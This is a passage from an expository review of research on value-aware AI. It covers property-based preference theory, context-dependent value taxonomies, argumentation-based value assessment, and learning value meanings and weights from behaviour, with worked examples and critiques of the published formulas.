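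The traveller who gives efficiency more weight on business trips than on leisure trips fits the changing-weights version. Both values count on both trips, so each route has the same bundle on both, and a single ranking of bundles can't place the city route first on one trip and the highway first on the other. To reproduce the reversal, the theory has to drop a value on one of the trips, let the weighing relation change, or include the trip's purpose in the bundles. Dietrich and List show that moving the context into the bundles is almost always possible, except in theories where some feature of the context already counts as relevant and also changes the weighing.

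Jamie Dreier thinks little is at stake between moral theories that agree on every verdict. Dietrich and List think anyone who takes moral reasons seriously should disagree, because a moral theory is also supposed to explain what makes an act right. They compare this to science, where two theories can fit all the same observations and still describe the world differently.

Dietrich and List suggest using verbal reports to decide between explanations that fit the same choices. They caution that people may know fairly well which properties they cared about in a choice without knowing what made them care, as when a default setting or a smell influences them. An interviewer can therefore trust answers to "what mattered to you here?" more than answers to "what about the situation made it matter?"

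### Ranking bundles and adding weights

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz observes that the theory resembles multi-attribute utility theory. The main difference is that the weighing relation can rank whole bundles of properties in any order. Adding up weights can produce a ranking only if the ranking is "separable", meaning that adding the same property to two bundles never changes which ranks higher. This is the independence condition applied to bundles.

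The diner who wants red wine with beef and white wine with fish violates separability. A weighing relation can still rank {beef, red} above {beef, white} and {fish, white} above {fish, red}. In moral philosophy, Jonathan Dancy similarly argues that the illegality of an act usually counts against it but can count in its favour, for example when someone breaks a law to protest against it. Dietrich and List call separable theories "atomistic" and non-separable ones "holistic".

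An additive model can represent the cake guest's preferences without a holistic ranking. If large, medium and small pieces get 3, 2 and 1 points and politeness gets more than 2, the totals put the bundles in the right order. Including politeness as a property resolves the apparent inconsistency, but the model's grounding map must then depend on what else is on offer.

Dietrich and List also discuss a harder case. Many people would save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment before curing one young person of a terminal illness, and would save several billion from a very slight impairment before saving the 10,000. Yet they would cure the one young person before helping the billions, so their judgments form a cycle. Dietrich and List assign total welfare of 5,000 to curing the young person, 10,000 to helping the 10,000, and 15,000 to helping the billions. They also call an option "disrespectful"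 if choosing it costs someone far more than any other person would lose under an alternative. Helping the billions is disrespectful only when the cure is also available. If every respectful option ranks above every disrespectful one, and options otherwise rank by welfare, all three judgments follow from a ranking without cycles. An additive model can also match them by subtracting more than 10,000 for disrespect.

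Additive models with fixed weights fail when the relevant property belongs to the context alone. "The agent is Alf" is true of every option Alf has, so its weight adds the same amount to every total and cannot affect the ranking. In a ranking of whole bundles of properties, the same property can change how the other properties compare. To keep an additive model, an analyst has to let the weights change with the context or find a property that differs between the options, such as "my child's welfare".

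The freedom to rank bundles in any order makes the ranking hard to learn. Ten yes-or-no properties can form 1,024 bundles, but an additive model needs only ten weights to rank them all. Weights learned from some bundles also apply to bundles the person has never faced, about which an unrestricted ranking gives no information. Dietrich and List do show how to predict choices in new contexts. Bonnie, for example, cares only about size, so an observer can predict what she will take from a basket of unfamiliar fruit. But this works because the new fruits reduce to bundles she has already compared.

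The ranking also puts one bundle above another without measuring by how much, so it provides no difference in scores to use in the Bradley–Terry formula. As it stands, the theory doesn't cover a person who chooses the better option 80% of the time. A researcher with noisy data would have to assign numbers to the bundles before using the formula.

### Can a free choice of properties explain anything?

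Dietrich and List accept the obvious objection that, if the list of properties has no limits, a researcher can explain any behaviour by inventing suitable ones. Suppose the list includes properties like "being the medium piece at Tuesday's dinner", which only one option in one context can have. The researcher can then rank whatever the person chose above whatever they passed over, and both conditions hold automatically. Such an explanation is worthless, since it amounts to saying that the person took the medium piece on Tuesday because they preferred to.

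Dietrich and List reply that the theory becomes testable once the researcher commits to a list of properties. If the list contains only sizes, the cake guest's choices refute the theory. They point out that even a partial commitment can be enough. If at most three properties ever matter at once, there are at most 2³ = 8 bundles in any context, so a person who ranked nine options without ties would refute that hypothesis. They add that standard theory has the same weakness, since its predictions depend on how finely the researcher describes the options. On their view, all sciences rely on such background assumptions. When Mercury strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, some astronomers saved the theory for a time by assuming there was another planet, which they called Vulcan.

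The reply shows that the theory isn't empty and is no worse off than its rival. But it doesn't settle which list of properties a researcher should use, and the theory's explanations depend mostly on that choice. Dietrich and List recommend leaving out properties that make no difference to choices, using evidence other than choices, and preferring explanations in which few properties matter and the same ones matter in every context. They acknowledge that these last two aims can conflict. William's behaviour, for example, has a simple explanation if chocolate changes what he cares about. If he always cares about the same things, the list of them has to be longer and less believable.

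Dietrich and List argue from theorems and invented examples, and in the 2012 paper they explicitly leave a detailed empirical comparison with rival accounts to others. Their theory can describe many effects that psychologists have documented, such as framing, but this is weak support because the modeller has so much freedom in choosing the properties. A better test would be to fix the list of properties after observing the guest at a few dinners, then predict what she takes from a plate she hasn't seen before.

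## Osman and d'Inverno: value taxonomies whose meaning and importance change by community

Dietrich and List leave it to the researcher to list the properties that might matter, and their theory covers only whether a property counts, not how much. Software that reasons about values also needs a link from a word like "fairness" to conditions a program can test, and a record of how much each condition matters to the people concerned. Osman and d'Inverno (2024) propose a model with both in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*. Their main example is a mutual-aid app whose communities mean different things by fairness.

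### Labels, properties and importance

The model represents a value as a taxonomy, a diagram in which general ideas branch into more specific ones. Formally, a taxonomy is a triple V = (N, E, I). N is the set of nodes, made up of label nodes, which stand for abstract concepts such as "reciprocity", and property nodes, which stand for conditions that a computer can check, such as "this member has offered help more often than asking for it". E is the set of edges, each running from a more general node to a more specific one. I is the importance function, which gives a node a number or leaves its importance undefined. Osman and d'Inverno use a scale from −1 (opposition) through 0 (indifference) to 1 (utmost importance).

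The diagram is a directed acyclic graph, meaning that no path along the edges leads back to its starting node. A node can have several parents, so "equal treatment" can sit under both "social justice" and "equality". Property nodes must be at the bottom, because a checkable condition shouldn't be more general than an abstract idea. A label node can also be at the bottom if nobody has yet worked out how to check it.

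A property node serves as a grounding map, and its importance is a weight. Properties can describe actions as well as outcomes, so the model can also represent a rule such as "never lie".

### Why importance has to average

Osman and d'Inverno require importance to be coherent, which means that a parent's importance must be an aggregate of its children's. They want the aggregation function A to have three features:

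- Symmetry: the order of the children makes no difference.
- Idempotence: if every child has importance i, so does the parent.
- Monotonicity: raising a child's importance never lowers the parent's.

Suppose the children have importances 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. By monotonicity, the parent's importance is at least A(0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and at most A(0.8, 0.8, 0.8), which by idempotence are 0.2 and 0.8. A parent's importance therefore always lies between those of its least and most important children. Together with symmetry, this makes A an averaging operator. The median, minimum and maximum also satisfy all three properties, but Osman and d'Inverno choose the ordinary mean because it is simple.

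People rarely supply a number for every node, so an algorithm fills the gaps. If all the children have numbers, the parent gets their mean. If the parent and all but one of the children have numbers, the last child gets the number that makes the children's mean equal the parent's number. For example, if a parent is at 0.6 and one of its two children is at 0.4, the other gets 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8. The algorithm repeats these steps until nothing changes, and it stops with an error message if a parent's number contradicts its children's. It can also produce impossible numbers. A parent at 0.9 with one of two children at 0.2 would give the other child 1.6, and the published pseudocode doesn't check for this.

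In *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (2024), a shorter version of the paper, Osman and d'Inverno remark that people aren't always coherent, but that AI systems can be and so can help people become more coherent. But what they call incoherence isn't always a mistake. Someone may care a great deal about fairness and think that each condition anyone has proposed captures only a little of it. The averaging rule doesn't allow this, because under it fairness can't be more important than the most important node beneath it.

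### Fairness in two communities

uHelp, an app from the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona, lets people ask their social network for help, such as covering a shift or lending chairs for a party. When the developers discussed it with an association of single parents, fairness meant a balance of give and take, so that nobody could keep asking for help without offering any. A community that supports older people rejected this definition because it wanted its older members to feel free to ask for help without volunteering. It took fairness to mean sharing the work equally among the volunteers.

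The general taxonomy includes both meanings of fairness, with one branch for reciprocity and one for fair treatment. The reciprocity branch contains "balanced give and take", which has two property nodes. Property p₁ compares a member's requests with the number of times they offered help, and p₂ compares requests with the number of times they were chosen to help. Osman and d'Inverno imagine that p₂ came first and unfairly blocked members whose offers nobody took up, so p₁ was added. The fair treatment branch contains "balanced division of labour", whose property p₃ holds if the distribution of tasks among volunteers is close enough to equal. It also contains "fitting reward", which cannot yet be checked.

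A context-based taxonomy V_c = (N, E, I_c) keeps the general taxonomy's nodes and edges but replaces its importance function with I_c, which is specific to context c. A community that needs a new condition adds it to the general taxonomy, and a community that doesn't want a condition sets that condition's importance to zero. Osman and d'Inverno made up importance numbers for the three properties to illustrate this. The other figures below are calculated by taking means.

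| Node | Supporting older people | Single parents |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ (requests against offers) | 0 | 0.8 |
| p₂ (requests against times chosen) | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced give and take | 0 | 0.4 |
| Reciprocity | 0 | 0.4 |
| p₃ (equal share of tasks) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Balanced division of labour | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Fair treatment | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Fairness | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The single parents in this example now care about equal shares as well as give and take. "Fitting reward" has no number, so the algorithm copies its sibling's (0.9 or 0.7), although neither community asked for it.

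Osman and d'Inverno use zero to remove a node, but the mean counts it as a very low score. Among the single parents, reciprocity gets 0.4 instead of 0.8 because the mean includes a definition they rejected. For the community supporting older people, Osman and d'Inverno write that the upper nodes inherit the 0.9 of p₃. This is true of fairness only if the irrelevant branches are pruned before averaging, but their algorithms average first. Pruning first would give fairness an importance of 0.9 in that community and 0.75 among the single parents, so the order of the two steps determines which community seems to care more about fairness.

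Context can be described as changing either the weights or the grounding maps, depending on the level of the taxonomy. The definitions of p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the same in every community, so only the weights change at the bottom level. But those weights determine what "fairness" refers to, so one can equally say that fairness has a different grounding map in each community.

### Scoring behaviour

To measure how well some behaviour fits a community's values, Osman and d'Inverno use an additive model with importance as the weight, and divide the total by the number of properties:

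A(e, V_c) = [I_c(p₁)·sd(e, p₁) + … + I_c(pₙ)·sd(e, pₙ)] / n

Here e is the person or group whose behaviour is scored, and sd(e, p) measures how far that behaviour satisfies property p. In Osman and d'Inverno's example, p₁ has importance 1 and satisfaction 0.5, while p₃ has importance 0.5 and satisfaction 0.9, so the score is (0.5 + 0.45)/2 = 0.475.

The formula doesn't use the label nodes, so once the properties have their numbers, changing fairness from 0.45 to 0.9 doesn't affect the score. Osman and d'Inverno keep the labels mainly because people need them to discuss and revise what a value means.

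The same behaviour can count as fair in one community and unfair in the other. Suppose a group's members ask for much more help than they offer, but its volunteers share the work well, so satisfaction is −0.9 for p₁ and 0.8 for p₃. Leaving out properties with zero importance, the group scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 by the standards of the community supporting older people. By the single parents' standards, it scores (0.8 × −0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8)/2 = −0.08. The signs of these scores are informative, but their sizes aren't comparable, because the formula divides by the number of properties and not by their total importance. Perfect behaviour would score 0.9 in the first community and only 0.75 in the second.

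Averaging also hides conflict. The 0.475 above could also describe a group with perfect reciprocity (1) whose division of labour fails the test (−0.1). Similarly, if a community strongly supports one child of a node and strongly opposes the other, the parent gets an importance of 0, the same as if nobody cared about either.

The score also depends on choices that engineers make. For p₁, R is a member's offers divided by their requests. Satisfaction is R − 1 if R is at most 1, and (R − 1)/(R_max − 1) if R is higher, where R_max is a ceiling the engineer picks. A member who offers help twice as often as they ask for it gets 0.5 with a ceiling of 3 and 0.1 with a ceiling of 11. An importance of 0.8, like any weight, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale.

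Osman and d'Inverno's own formula inverts the ratio, dividing requests by offers. With a ceiling of 5, a member who made six requests and three offers would score 0.25 instead of −0.5, so the formula rewards the greedy behaviour that the single parents wanted to prevent. This must be a mistake, since the text describes the opposite rule. But a mistake like it could give a community the wrong result even if its members agreed on every importance number, because stakeholders discuss the labels while engineers write the properties.

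### Where the numbers come from

To build the taxonomy for a new context, the algorithm calls a function, GetImportance, for each property node and then spreads the results through the graph. Osman and d'Inverno leave this function for future work, saying only that stakeholders could provide the importance numbers or that software could learn them from similar past situations. This is a large gap, because GetImportance is the part of the model that would determine how context affects importance. The definition also makes the numbers in a context independent of those in the general taxonomy, so a community that joins uHelp starts without any.

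A collaboration with the Hospital del Mar in Barcelona gives some idea of how hard it is to get the numbers and definitions from experts. The hospital works with four standard principles of medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. Ranking them was apparently easy. Osman and d'Inverno report that three doctors all ranked justice first, followed by non-maleficence, autonomy and beneficence.

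Defining the principles was much harder. In *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues describe months of discussions with three of the hospital's doctors. For beneficence and non-maleficence, the discussions produced a general formula that compares a patient's condition before and after treatment, using variables such as frailty, pain and independence in daily life, but they did not settle the exact functions. For autonomy, the doctors agreed on three norms: inform patients, respect their wishes and don't pressure them. They found no clear norms for justice, which doctors at the hospital had ranked first. Because the discussions were slow and captured only three people's views, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues designed a questionnaire in which many doctors and nurses would judge invented patient cases.

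*Towards Automating the Design of Value-Aligned Clinical Protocols* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the group, proposes an algorithm that scores each treatment on each of the four principles separately, without importance numbers. Surgery on a seriously ill patient, for example, promises a large benefit but always does some harm, and the ethical theory behind the principles gives them no fixed order for such cases. The algorithm offers the clinician every treatment that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative does better on one principle without doing worse on another. The clinician can see the conflict but has to resolve it without the algorithm's help. The researchers have not yet analysed the algorithm's effects on the hospital's own protocols. According to the *Medical Protocols* page of VALAWAI, the EU-funded project behind this work, the aim is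 a tool that gives staff feedback on the actions they are considering.

### Firefighters and the state of their equipment

Osman, Rodriguez-Soto and Sabater-Mir (2025), in *Instilling Organisational Values in Firefighters through Simulation-Based Training*, note that many fire services in Ecuador emphasise self-sacrifice, while the Catalan Fire Brigade prioritises its firefighters' safety. They worked with members of the Catalan brigade to define two values that often conflict. "Professionalism" means following procedure and limiting risk, and "proximity" means responding quickly to the community's needs.

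Their simulation puts one firefighter in a burning residential building with up to four occupants. Its 400 possible states combine the intensity of the fire, the number of people inside, the condition of the equipment, the firefighter's knowledge of the scene and the firefighter's health. Each action gets a score between −1 and 1 on each value, depending on the state. Containing the fire scores 0.8 for professionalism and 0.2 for proximity. Aggressive suppression scores 0.5 for proximity. Its professionalism score is 0.6 if the equipment is ready and 0.3 if it isn't.

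So context enters through the grounding maps. A firefighter who always weights the two values equally and looks only at these immediate scores would prefer aggressive suppression when the equipment is ready (0.55 to 0.50) and containment when it isn't (0.50 to 0.40).

The system would show trainees how they scored on both values and which Pareto-optimal courses of action they could have taken. Osman and colleagues have implemented it and simulated firefighters' actions, but they haven't yet tried it in real training, so there is no evidence that it improves trainees' decisions.

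### CAVA: priorities instead of numbers

Another way to handle conflicting values is to state which takes priority and let the arguments for each option compete. McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues do this in *CAVA* (Contextual Argumentation for Value-based Assessment, 2026) with formal argumentation, a branch of AI in which an argument stands if every attack on it can be answered.

Like a value taxonomy, a CAVA model is a graph that connects abstract values to features, which are things a machine can observe. It uses priorities instead of importance numbers. Some priorities rank the possible states of a feature, such as a watered garden above a dry one, and others rank one value above another. The designer can leave any pair unranked. A context consists of the conditions that activate it and a list of parts to add to the model or remove from it. If two active contexts conflict, the more specific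 one takes precedence, meaning the one with all of the other's conditions and at least one more.

An argument in CAVA consists of an option, a feature that the option affects, and a chain of values leading from that feature to the top of the graph. Where the chains of two arguments meet, the priorities determine which argument attacks the other. An argument is acceptable if it attacks every argument that attacks it.

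McKinlay and colleagues use the example of a garden sprinkler that serves two values: functioning (keeping the garden watered) and conservation (not wasting water). Functioning normally has priority. When it rains, the garden gets watered whether or not the sprinkler runs, and functioning no longer has priority. Two options and two features give four arguments.

| Option and feature | Normal weather | Rain |
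|---|---|---|
| Switch on; state of the garden | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Leave off; state of the garden | Defeated | Acceptable |
| Switch on; water use | Defeated | Defeated |
| Leave off; water use | Defeated | Acceptable |

In normal weather, the only acceptable argument is for switching the sprinkler on. In rain, there is still an acceptable argument for switching it on, but there is an acceptable argument for leaving it off for each value, so the system should leave it off. The chain of values in each argument also explains the decision.

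An additive model with fixed weights gives the same answers. Suppose functioning has weight 0.7 and conservation 0.3, and each option scores 1 or 0 on each value. In normal weather, switching on gets 0.7 and leaving off gets 0.3. In rain, switching on still gets 0.7, but leaving off gets 1. CAVA also has to change the priorities. If functioning kept its priority in rain, the argument from saving water would lose to the arguments from watering the garden, and the two options would tie. A low-priority value in CAVA can't break a tie the way a low-weight value can in the additive model.

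McKinlay and colleagues say CAVA goes further than Osman and d'Inverno's model because a context can change which values and features the model considers, as well as their importance. The difference is smaller than they suggest, since Osman and d'Inverno can add nodes to the general taxonomy and set the importance of unwanted ones to zero. A clearer advantage is that a CAVA context can change the predicted results of an option, as the rain does, or the ranking of a feature's states.

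Someone still has to write the priorities for CAVA, just as someone has to supply the numbers for the taxonomy. McKinlay and colleagues haven't yet built a software implementation or tested the framework with people. Its rule for resolving conflicts works only when one context is more specific than the other. Suppose a heatwave puts functioning first and a water shortage puts conservation first. If both occur at once, neither set of conditions contains the other, and the framework doesn't define a combined model for the sprinkler to use.

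## Learning grounding maps and weights from behaviour: the firefighter and road-network experiments

Value taxonomies and CAVA have no way to learn what people care about from what they do. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, who devised the example of the traveller with two routes, have built a method that learns both grounding maps and weights from data. It first uses experts' comparisons to learn what each value means, then uses a person's behaviour to estimate how much that person cares about each value. In tests with simulated firefighters and drivers, the method reproduced behaviour almost perfectly, but it learned the wrong weights for some of the drivers.

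### Three assumptions

The method deals with sequences of decisions. At each step the world is in some state, such as a car being on a particular stretch of road, and the person takes an action, such as turning left. The list of states and actions from start to finish is a trajectory. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues make three assumptions about how people evaluate trajectories:

1. A trajectory's score on a value is the sum of the scores of its steps. Each value therefore has its own reward function Rᵢ(s, a), which scores action a in state s.
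2. A person's overall score for a trajectory is a weighted sum of its scores on the values, and no weight is negative.
3. The person chooses rationally by this overall score. Other considerations, such as personal needs, only break ties.

Because the rewards are additive, the researchers can combine a person's values into a single reward function, w₁·R₁(s, a) + … + wₘ·Rₘ(s, a), and use standard algorithms. But the assumptions exclude some ordinary attitudes. For example, step-by-step scoring can't represent a passenger who tolerates one bumpy stretch but not three in a row, unless the state includes a count of the bumps. The rationality assumption is the strongest of the three. Under it, a driver who makes a detour to pick up a child would appear not to mind wasting time.

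The method also takes the list of values as given and assumes that people roughly agree on what each value means. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that this agreement can fail and mention the rival definitions of fairness that Osman and d'Inverno describe.

### Learning what each value means

Behaviour alone is a poor source for grounding maps. If someone who cares only about safety always picks action a over actions b and c, any reward function that scores a highest will fit, however it ranks b and c. The method therefore asks experts to compare pairs of trajectories on one value at a time and to grade the difference. The grade y is a number between 0 and 1:

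y = exp A(τ) / [exp A(τ) + exp A(τ′)]

Here A(τ) is the true score of trajectory τ on the value. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, but y measures how much better one trajectory is than the other, not how often someone would choose it. For example, a score difference of 0.8 in favour of the better trajectory gives it a y of 0.69.

A neural network then searches for a reward function R̂ that reproduces the grades (the hat marks an estimate). For each pair it computes its own grade p, by putting R̂'s totals for the two trajectories into the same formula. Training reduces the loss

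L = −(1/N) Σ [y·log p + (1 − y)·log(1 − p)]

where the sum runs over the N pairs. The loss is smallest when p equals y for every pair. The formula for y implies that log[y/(1 − y)] = A(τ) − A(τ′), so a network that matches the grade also matches the difference in scores. If a chain of comparisons links all the trajectories, the network gets every difference right, and its scores equal the true ones plus some constant C. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove this and show that the constant is harmless. It adds the same amount to every trajectory's total, so it can't change which of two trajectories ranks higher, whatever the weights.

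The proof covers only trajectories in the data, so the network has to generalise to score new ones. When the true reward is a weighted sum of p features, p + 1 well-chosen trajectories are enough to recover it completely. The researchers couldn't count on these conditions, so they used 10,000 comparisons per value for the firefighters and 7,000 for the drivers.

Grading trajectories takes experts more work than saying which one is better, but order alone can leave the weights impossible to find. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three options. Suppose A scores (1, 0) on two values, B scores (0, 1), and C scores either (0.3, 0.3) or (0.3, 0.7). Both versions of C put the options in the same order on each value, so comparisons on each value can't distinguish them. Suppose also that a person ranks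 A first, B second and C last. If C scores (0.3, 0.3), weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce the ranking, with totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. If C scores (0.3, 0.7), no weights reproduce it, because ranking A above B requires more weight on the first value, and C then always beats B.

Real experts are unlikely to produce grades like 0.69. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest instead asking people to rate trajectories on a scale and using the ratings in place of A in the formula. A rating of 5 against a rating of 3 would then count as a difference of 2. This makes the rating scale the unit of measurement, so the earlier problem with units recurs. If experts spread their comfort ratings twice as widely as their safety ratings for differences that matter equally, the learned comfort scores will be stretched and the weight on comfort will be too small.

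### Learning how much each value counts

To find one person's weights, the method needs a record of what the person does. It summarises the record as visit frequencies, where μ(s, a) is how often the person takes action a in state s during an average trajectory. The algorithm is a version of inverse reinforcement learning called maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. It starts from a guess at the weights and repeats four steps:

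1. Combine the values' reward functions into one, using the current weights.
2. Work out how someone with that reward function would behave under the softmax rule, which makes actions more likely the better their long-run prospects. The result is a policy, meaning a probability for each action in each state.
3. Compute the visit frequencies μ̂(s, a) that this policy would produce.
4. Update every weight by the rule

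wᵢ ← wᵢ + η · Σ [μ(s, a) − μ̂(s, a)] · Rᵢ(s, a)

The sum runs over all states and actions, and η is a small step size. Visit frequencies multiplied by rewards add up to the average total for value i, so the sum equals the person's average total minus the average total predicted by the current weights. For example, if a driver's trips average −4.8 on efficiency and the predicted trips average −5.0, the sum is 0.2 and the weight on efficiency goes up. "Maximum entropy" refers to the softmax rule in step 2, which describes the most random behaviour that still achieves the observed totals.

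The weights stop changing when the predicted and observed totals agree on every value. Different sets of weights may produce the same totals, and the algorithm stops at the first such set it reaches, which may not be the true one.

### Simulated firefighters

The firefighter test extends the simulation in which professionalism can conflict with proximity. It adds a floor level and actions for using the stairs, for a total of 1,200 states and seven actions. Each mission lasts 50 actions.

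Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues checked the learned grounding maps on 1,000 random pairs of trajectories, using six different weightings of the two values. The learned maps ranked more than 98% of the pairs the same way as the true maps. Some errors remained because the true scores follow rules that depend on details such as whether the equipment is ready, and these rules are harder for the network to learn than simple sums.

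The algorithm then recovered the weights of six simulated firefighters to within about 0.002. For example, it estimated weights of 0.201 and 0.800 for a firefighter whose actual weights were 0.2 for professionalism and 0.8 for proximity. The model with both learned maps and weights ranked over 99% of random pairs correctly.

This test is easier than it sounds because the researchers computed μ directly from the simulated firefighters' policies, which gave the algorithm exact visit frequencies instead of estimates from a limited number of missions. The firefighters also followed the softmax rule that the algorithm assumes. The result shows that the method can recover weights when its assumptions hold and data are unlimited.

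Estimates from real data would be much less precise, because few firefighters will have 50 comparable missions on record. Moving 0.2 of weight from proximity to professionalism raises the average professionalism total by only about 0.13. Averages over the study's 1,000 simulated missions varied by roughly 0.04, but averages over 50 missions would vary by about 0.17, which is enough to hide that increase.

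### Simulated drivers

The second test uses part of Shanghai's road network. The states are 714 road segments, and a driver chooses the next segment at each junction until reaching a fixed destination. The three values are sustainability (low fuel use), comfort and efficiency (short travel time). The driver's scores on all three are negative costs, which the researchers computed by multiplying each segment's length by a rate for its road type.

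Fuel cost and time cost often rise and fall together in this network. A primary road has a lower rate than a residential street for both fuel (12 against 20) and time (14 against 67), although its comfort cost is much higher (30 against 1). A longer route also tends to use more of both fuel and time. If fuel cost and time cost were equal on every route, a driver's total cost would depend only on the sum of the weights on sustainability and efficiency. Someone who cared only about time and comfort would then drive like someone who cared only about fuel and comfort, if both gave comfort the same weight.

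The correlation in the network, though imperfect, was strong enough to mislead the algorithm. Here are the weights for four of the ten simulated drivers, in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency.

| True weights | Learned weights | Random pairs of trajectories ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |
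| 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 | 99.8% |

The driver in the top row gives sustainability no weight, yet the learned model gives it a weight of about 0.15. Even so, the error in visit frequencies fell to exactly zero for all ten drivers in every repetition, so the learned models chose the same routes as the drivers from every starting point, apart from ties. The grounding maps didn't cause the wrong weight, since they ranked all the test pairs correctly under every weighting.

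Two drivers with different weights had almost identical average scores, so an observer would have great difficulty telling them apart by their behaviour. The first gave sustainability a weight of 0, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, and averaged −6.798 on sustainability, −8.991 on comfort and −4.819 on efficiency. The second weighted all three values equally and averaged −6.796, −8.993 and −4.819.

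Correlation is probably not the only cause. Unlike the firefighters, the simulated drivers always took the best route. A small change in a firefighter's weights slightly changes how often the firefighter takes each action, but a small change in a driver's weights usually has no effect because the same route is still the best. As with the two-route traveller, choices without noise only narrow the possible weights to a range.

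An error in the weights starts to matter when circumstances change. Suppose everyone, including the top-row driver, switches to solar-powered cars, so that routes no longer differ in sustainability. The real driver still weights efficiency twice as heavily as comfort, but the learned weights for the two are almost equal (0.447 and 0.405), so the model would send the driver on slow, comfortable routes.

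More recordings of the same trips wouldn't correct the learned model, because it already predicts them perfectly. Comparisons between routes the driver wouldn't normally take could help. The model ranks about one in 20 random pairs of routes incorrectly, so asking this driver to compare 100 random pairs should expose about five mistakes. The most useful pairs would have one route that is faster and another that burns less fuel.

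### Letting the weights depend on context

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues imagine a driver who generally favours efficiency but switches to sustainability in densely populated areas. Their method can't represent this driver, because it gives each person a single set of weights. Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt (2025), in *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems*, propose an extension that can. Person j's score for option e in context c is

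Uⱼ(c, e) = Wⱼ(c) · G(e)

This is the additive model, where the dot denotes the weighted sum. The grounding map G is the same for everyone and depends only on features of the option, such as a route's length and average speed. Each person has their own weight function Wⱼ, which takes features of the context, such as whether the trip is for business or leisure, and returns that person's weights.

The model assumes that the meaning of a value stays fixed and only a person's weights change. A route's sustainability score is the same on every trip, so the model has to attribute any change in preference to the weights. A designer could also make the features depend on context, but this model does not.

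Learning requires two sets of data. Experts compare options on each value, and each person compares options overall, with the context recorded. The learning problem then has two levels:

- Among all grounding maps, keep those that minimise the error on the experts' comparisons.
- Using one of these maps, find the weight functions that minimise the error on people's own choices.

A learning algorithm can minimise a loss equal to the error on personal choices plus λ times the error on the experts' comparisons. A large λ keeps the learned meanings of the values consistent with those comparisons. If λ is too small, the algorithm can redefine "sustainability" as whatever best predicts what people choose.

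Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that a flexible weight function could give someone different values at 9:00 and at 9:01. They consider this unreasonable for a human and recommend limiting the number of contexts that have their own weights. An algorithm could, for example, group similar contexts or learn simple rules that people can read and check.

They described this architecture without implementing it. In a 2026 paper on whole societies, three of the same researchers, or colleagues of theirs, still list context-dependent weights as future work. Other groups have built systems with related features. In *Learning What Matters Now* (Cao et al., 2026), an agent infers the current trade-offs between its objectives and adapts when they change. It did better after such changes than agents with fixed weights, but the tests involved queues, mazes and simulated control tasks, not human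 values. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* is closer to the idea of readable rules, because a language model turns a user's feedback into rules about how a robot should move in different surroundings, and another component converts those rules into numerical weights.

### What Swiss train passengers' choices show

The 2025 study of societies by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used a Swiss survey in which 388 train passengers each chose between two routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, price, number of changes and headway (the time between trains). The researchers assumed three values: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. They labelled the faster route as better for time, the cheaper one as better for cost, and the one with fewer changes and a shorter headway as more comfortable, without asking passengers what the values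 meant.

The study tested how strictly the meanings of the values should be protected, but it didn't vary the context for any one person. The results below are for models with one set of weights for all passengers.

| How the model learns | Choices it reproduces | Agreement with the labels for time |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding maps first, then weights with the maps frozen | 75.0% | 100% |
| Maps and weights together, with priority for the maps | 80.7% | 100% |
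| Maps and weights together, without that priority | 89.5% | 64% |
| A single reward function, without any values | 96.4% | About 50% or less |

Letting the maps and weights adjust to each other improved the fit without changing the order of options on any value. Removing the priority improved the fit further, but the slower route then often scored better on "time", so the weight on that score would no longer describe how much anyone cares about saving time.

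Even full agreement with the labels doesn't guarantee a meaningful map. In 28% of comparisons, one route had fewer changes and the other had a shorter headway, so the researchers left the comfort label open. The 80.7% model put almost all its weight on comfort, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that the open labels allowed this. The network that computed comfort also received price and travel time as inputs, so its comfort score could have depended a good deal on both.

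The algorithm then divided passengers into groups with different weights. With three groups, the model reproduced 84.5% of choices. The largest group, about 262 people, put a weight of 0.92 on comfort. About 88 people put most weight on time (0.70), and about 38 put most on cost (0.89). The algorithm had no data on why people were travelling, yet business travellers made up 23% of the group that prioritised time, compared with 9% of all passengers. Shoppers made up 16% of the group that prioritised cost, compared with 8% overall.

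This is consistent with people valuing time more on business trips, but it isn't evidence that any individual's weights change. Each passenger had the same trip purpose in all nine choices, so the comparison is between different people. The time group also had higher incomes than average, which could explain their priorities on any kind of trip. And 16% of the cost group is only about six people.

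*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the grouping method to sequences of decisions. Its algorithm needs only simple comparisons, not grades, and keeps collecting new ones about the behaviour it has learned so far. In a simulation with 15 firefighters who shared five weightings among them, the learned groups reproduced about 97% of the firefighters' preferences in test data. In some runs, though, two groups had weights that ranked trajectories differently but led to the same policy, so the difference could not be seen in how the groups acted.

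### Why separate weights for each context are harder to find

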